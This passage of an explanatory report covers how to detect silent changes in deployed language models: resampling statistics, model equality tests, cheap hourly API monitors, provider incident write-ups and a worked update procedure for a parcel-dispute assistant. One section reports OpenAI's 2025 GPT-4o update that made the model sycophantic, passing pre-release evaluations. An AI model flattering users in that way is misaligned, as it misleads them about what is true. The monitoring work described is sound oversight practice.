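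Repeated runs don't replace additional scenarios. If the company runs 400 scenarios ten times each, it has 4,000 results per version but only 400 independent situations. If the answers hardly vary between runs, treating all 4,000 as independent makes the margin of error about three times too small. The company can avoid this by resampling whole scenarios:

1. Draw 400 scenarios at random from the 400, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each scenario together for both versions.
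2. Calculate $D$ from the drawn scenarios.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

Felicio followed the same principle in the study of compressed models, treating the 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units instead of the 802 compressed copies.

Testing many cues also raises the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent cues and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Holm's method controls this risk. For each cue, the company calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its limit. The limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0025, and at that limit the company needs about 750 scenarios instead of 392 for an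 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change.

### Comparing outputs from outside

A company that rents a model may not know that the provider has updated it. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose about changes to their models after release. All nine offered dated or numbered model names, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind "deepseek-chat" several times without changing the name. No provider published enough for an outsider to verify that the model in service was the one described in its safety documents. One person scored the providers, though a co-author checked the scores against the evidence.

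Researchers have developed statistical tests for this situation. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compare two collections of responses to the same prompts, one from a trusted reference and one from the service under test. They measure how similar two responses are by counting the positions at which their tokens match, and calculate

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{test,test}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref,test}}$$

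where each $\bar{k}$ is an average number of matches. Suppose two reference responses match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two responses from the service also match at 20, and one of each match at 17. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 34 = 6. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the researchers drew both collections from the reference many times.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" presents a test that compares a service's responses with those of the original model. With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. When a model had been fine-tuned on programming data, the test detected the change from responses to Wikipedia passages at least half of the time after a single pass through the data. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered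 Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven gave responses that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. On programming tasks, the distance between two services' responses was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.392), so a large distance did not necessarily mean a large difference in accuracy.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much weaker results for the same test. It detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is the rate false alarms alone would produce at the standard 5% significance level. The measured distance could also be large between two services running the same model with different software. Before relying on this test, a company should check that it can detect a version of the model that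 the company has quantised itself.

### Watching a service continuously

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made such monitoring much cheaper by using token probabilities. They send the letter "x", request a single token and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. After ten requests at each of two times, they average each candidate's log-probability at each time and measure how much the averages differ. They then repeatedly shuffle the 20 responses between the two times to see how often chance alone produces a difference this large.

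The table compares three methods on 290 altered copies of five models. The alterations included fine-tuning, adding random noise and deleting weights, and many were tiny. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to an altered copy than to an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for one test an hour at GPT-4.1's prices.

| What the method compares | AUC | Cost per year |
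|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Matching tokens in longer responses, as in model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra questions did well because the method compared accuracy question by question, so gains on some couldn't cancel losses on others. The uncertainty intervals of the first two methods overlap, but the first costs less than a thousandth as much as the second.

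Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 of 189 commercial services in over four months of hourly monitoring. Nobody confirmed the changes. Of the four providers the researchers contacted, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it regularly makes changes.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only 23% of the services they could reach returned log-probabilities. To test the rest, they use border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are practically tied. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is, to its minimum. Suppose an update widens the gap between two tied logits from 0 to 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to 52.5%. At 0.01, the software multiplies the gap by 100, and the probability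 rises to more than 99.99%. If one token is already far ahead, the same update has no visible effect.

The researchers find these prompts by trying random ones three times each and keeping those that give more than one answer. With five prompts and three responses to each, they reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and 0.87 when the models differed by a single step of fine-tuning. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which a provider had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

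Testing every day creates many chances for a false alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) handles this with e-values, which average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If the company keeps a running product of the daily e-values and raises an alarm when it reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long testing continues. The paper uses fixed prompts for every service, whereas border inputs are specific to one model and may stop working after a change.

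These monitors are very sensitive, but the prompt "x" contains no log, report or track record for the model to weigh. An alarm could result from a new weighting of sources, a slightly different tone or new server software. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't identify what changed, and suggest using it to trigger a closer investigation. *AgentProv* (2026) comes closer to testing decisions by applying a two-sample test to an AI agent's choice of tool. The parcel company could compare verdicts on a fixed set of disputes in the same way, but it would still need matched contrasts to find out which cue caused a change in verdicts.

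### What companies found after changes went wrong

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on 25 April and the company began to withdraw the update on 28 April. One contributing change was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

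The evaluations before release generally looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy specifically.

A sycophantic model may give too much weight to what the user believes. A matched contrast could have measured this by keeping a question the same and changing only the user's stated opinion. OpenAI reports no such measurement and publishes no accuracy scores for the two versions, so the case doesn't establish that a cue's influence changed while accuracy stayed the same. The case does show that a model can get good evaluation results despite an important change in its behaviour.

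The second case involved faulty infrastructure rather than new training. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic describes three overlapping bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. The other two disrupted the choice of tokens, so a Thai word, for example, might appear in an English answer.

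Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a fault this rare. Even if every misrouted request had failed, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.8 points at first, less than the standard error of a 90% score on a thousand-item benchmark (0.95 points). But once a request went to the wrong server, later requests from the same user would probably go there too, so some users had much worse results than the average suggested. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It did not report testing whether the bugs changed how Claude weighed evidence.

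In a third case, from 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding assistant and two related products to three separate changes, which Anthropic had resolved by 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the changes reached different groups of users at different times and didn't alter the model's weights. They didn't affect the programming interface either, so a monitor that sent test prompts through it would have missed them. The parcel company should therefore send some of its tests through the whole assistant, including its instructions, search tools and summaries.

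### A procedure for the parcel assistant

Suppose the company plans to move its assistant from 16 bits to 4. Before looking at any results, it sets limits on the changes it will accept. It might allow accuracy to fall by at most one point and the influence of each of three cues to change by at most 10 points: the track records, the date of a report and whether the log shows the full parcel number. The right limits depend on how much an error would harm drivers, customers and the company.

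Next, it saves the reference version's outputs while that version is still available. It runs the thousand benchmark cases, and the 800 unsettled scenarios for each cue, several times each, and stores the answers, any token probabilities, the exact model name, the prompt and all settings. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems in use, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of cases and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. The fresh set might include disputes from the depot's new crew, and the company should run both versions of the model on it.

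Between updates, a cheap monitor that sends a single letter can check the service every hour. If it raises an alarm, the company runs the full set of tests. The company should also run them whenever it changes the prompt, the search tool, the length of the files or the way the software summarises them, because the monitor won't detect those changes. In this example the company already knows the parameters will change, so it can go straight to the full tests.

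It then compares the answers on the benchmark. Accuracy rises from 90.0% to 90.2%, with 30 answers becoming right and 28 becoming wrong. McNemar's statistic is 2²/58, or 0.07, so there is no evidence of a change in accuracy. The flip rate of 5.8% is also typical of 4-bit models, so a company that made only this comparison would approve the new version.

Next, the company runs the cue contrasts on the exact 4-bit version it will use, with files as long as the real ones. Testing at another precision could mislead, because in Masud and Shefa's experiments the panda preference stayed at 1.03 to 1.10 times its original strength at 8 bits, and the large shifts appeared only at 4 bits. The company also repeats the identification questions and the cases with door-camera footage.

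The results might look like this, with effects in percentage points and intervals widened to allow for three cues:

| Cue | Reference | Changed | Difference | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track records | 50 | 33 | −17 | −23 to −11 | Beyond the limit |
| Date of report | 22 | 24 | +2 | −4 to +8 | Within the limit |
| Full parcel number | 20 | 13 | −7 | −13 to −1 | Undecided |

A cue passes only if its whole 95% interval lies between −10 and +10 points. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough to pass, because a small test can miss a large change. This rule requires more scenarios than detecting a change does. With 392 scenarios and a single cue, the interval extends 7 points either way, so the estimate has to be within 3 points of zero. An unchanged version would then pass only about 60% of the time. With 800 scenarios, it would pass about 96% of the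 time.

The parcel number's influence has fallen, but the interval doesn't show whether it fell by more than the limit, so the company needs to test that cue in more scenarios. The track records' influence has clearly fallen by more than the limit. If the assistant still names the better source 99% of the time, it can read the records but relies on them less.

If the company has both versions' parameters, it can use probes and activation swaps to find out where the records lose their effect. These methods can help explain why a contrast failed, but they can't replace running the contrast. Masud and Shefa found that both of their 4-bit quantisers preserved more than 99% of the weight change from fine-tuning, but the two moved the panda preference in opposite directions. Someone who compared only the weights would have expected almost no change in behaviour.

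Under its own limits, the company can't release this version. It could keep the assistant at 8 bits, try a different quantiser or rewrite the prompt, then rerun the contrasts. It might also argue that the new weighting is better, but it would have to show this using disputes that a camera or an investigation later settled, rather than raise the limit after seeing the result.

The company should also keep the original reference outputs after it approves a new version. If it compares each update only with the one before, five updates that each reduce the influence of the track records by 8 points could all seem acceptable, even though together they would reduce it from 50 points to 10.
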